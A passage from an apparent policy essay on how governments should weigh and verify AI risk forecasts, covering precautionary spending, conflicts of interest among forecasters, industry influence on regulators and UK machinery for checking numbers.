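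The American order shows how a government could misuse such rules. One provision discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios, and opponents of AI regulation could apply that description to almost any forecast of catastrophe. In June 2025 the American weather and ocean agency, NOAA, shut its public climate website, and the site's redirect notice cited the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the administration's science policies, reports in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* that the government hasn't explained which criterion the site failed.

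If a forecast fails a test, ministers should state it less confidently, but they should still be able to act on it. Suppose a company warns, without offering proof, that its next model could shut down hospital computers. A three-month precaution that costs £20 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage is worth taking if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. Rules that make companies report incidents or keep records need even less evidence in advance, because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument and list 15 policy goals of this kind.

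Companies could exploit this leniency, for example by raising an alarm that would burden a rival. Precautions based on an unchecked warning should therefore expire unless someone confirms the warning. Reassuring forecasts should get no such leniency. A minister who wants to relax a safety rule because dangerous AI is forecast to be ten years away should have to meet all six requirements first.

Independent funders have opinions too, and a second estimate from one of Coefficient Giving's grantees might lean towards early dates. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy distinguishes between having a conflict of interest, which means someone could gain from a result, and having a bias, which means they hold a strong view. A government can exclude people with conflicts, but if it excluded everyone with a view about AI, it would have no experts left. It can instead choose forecasters who disagree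 with one another and score them all on the same questions, whoever funds them.

### Who would do the checking?

All of this requires officials who understand AI well enough to question a company's numbers. Wei, who was a fellow at the American research organisation RAND, and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in early 2024. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as a way the industry influences policy, and in nine they mentioned companies controlling what information officials receive. Most didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The researchers interviewed nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the study lacks the companies' perspective.

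In the longer version of the paper, Wei and colleagues recommend better salaries and working conditions for regulators, AI training for government ethics offices, and reporting requirements that would let officials verify what companies tell them. They also recommend non-industry funding for academics and auditors. These ideas are sensible but broad, and raising regulators' salaries won't match what AI companies pay.

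Checking forecasts takes fewer people than regulating AI. The Government Analysis Function reports that HMRC, Britain's tax authority, already has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models. A similar team could check AI forecasts for the whole government, with help from AISI on capabilities and the new AI Economics Institute on growth.

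The prime minister's office could also catch bad numbers when it reviews announcements. The UK government's rules for ministers require departments to clear major announcements, speeches and press releases with the office at least 24 hours in advance. Young suggested that the office might appoint a chief statistician. That person couldn't rebuild an economic model in a day, but could ask who paid for it and hold the press release until the funder was identified.
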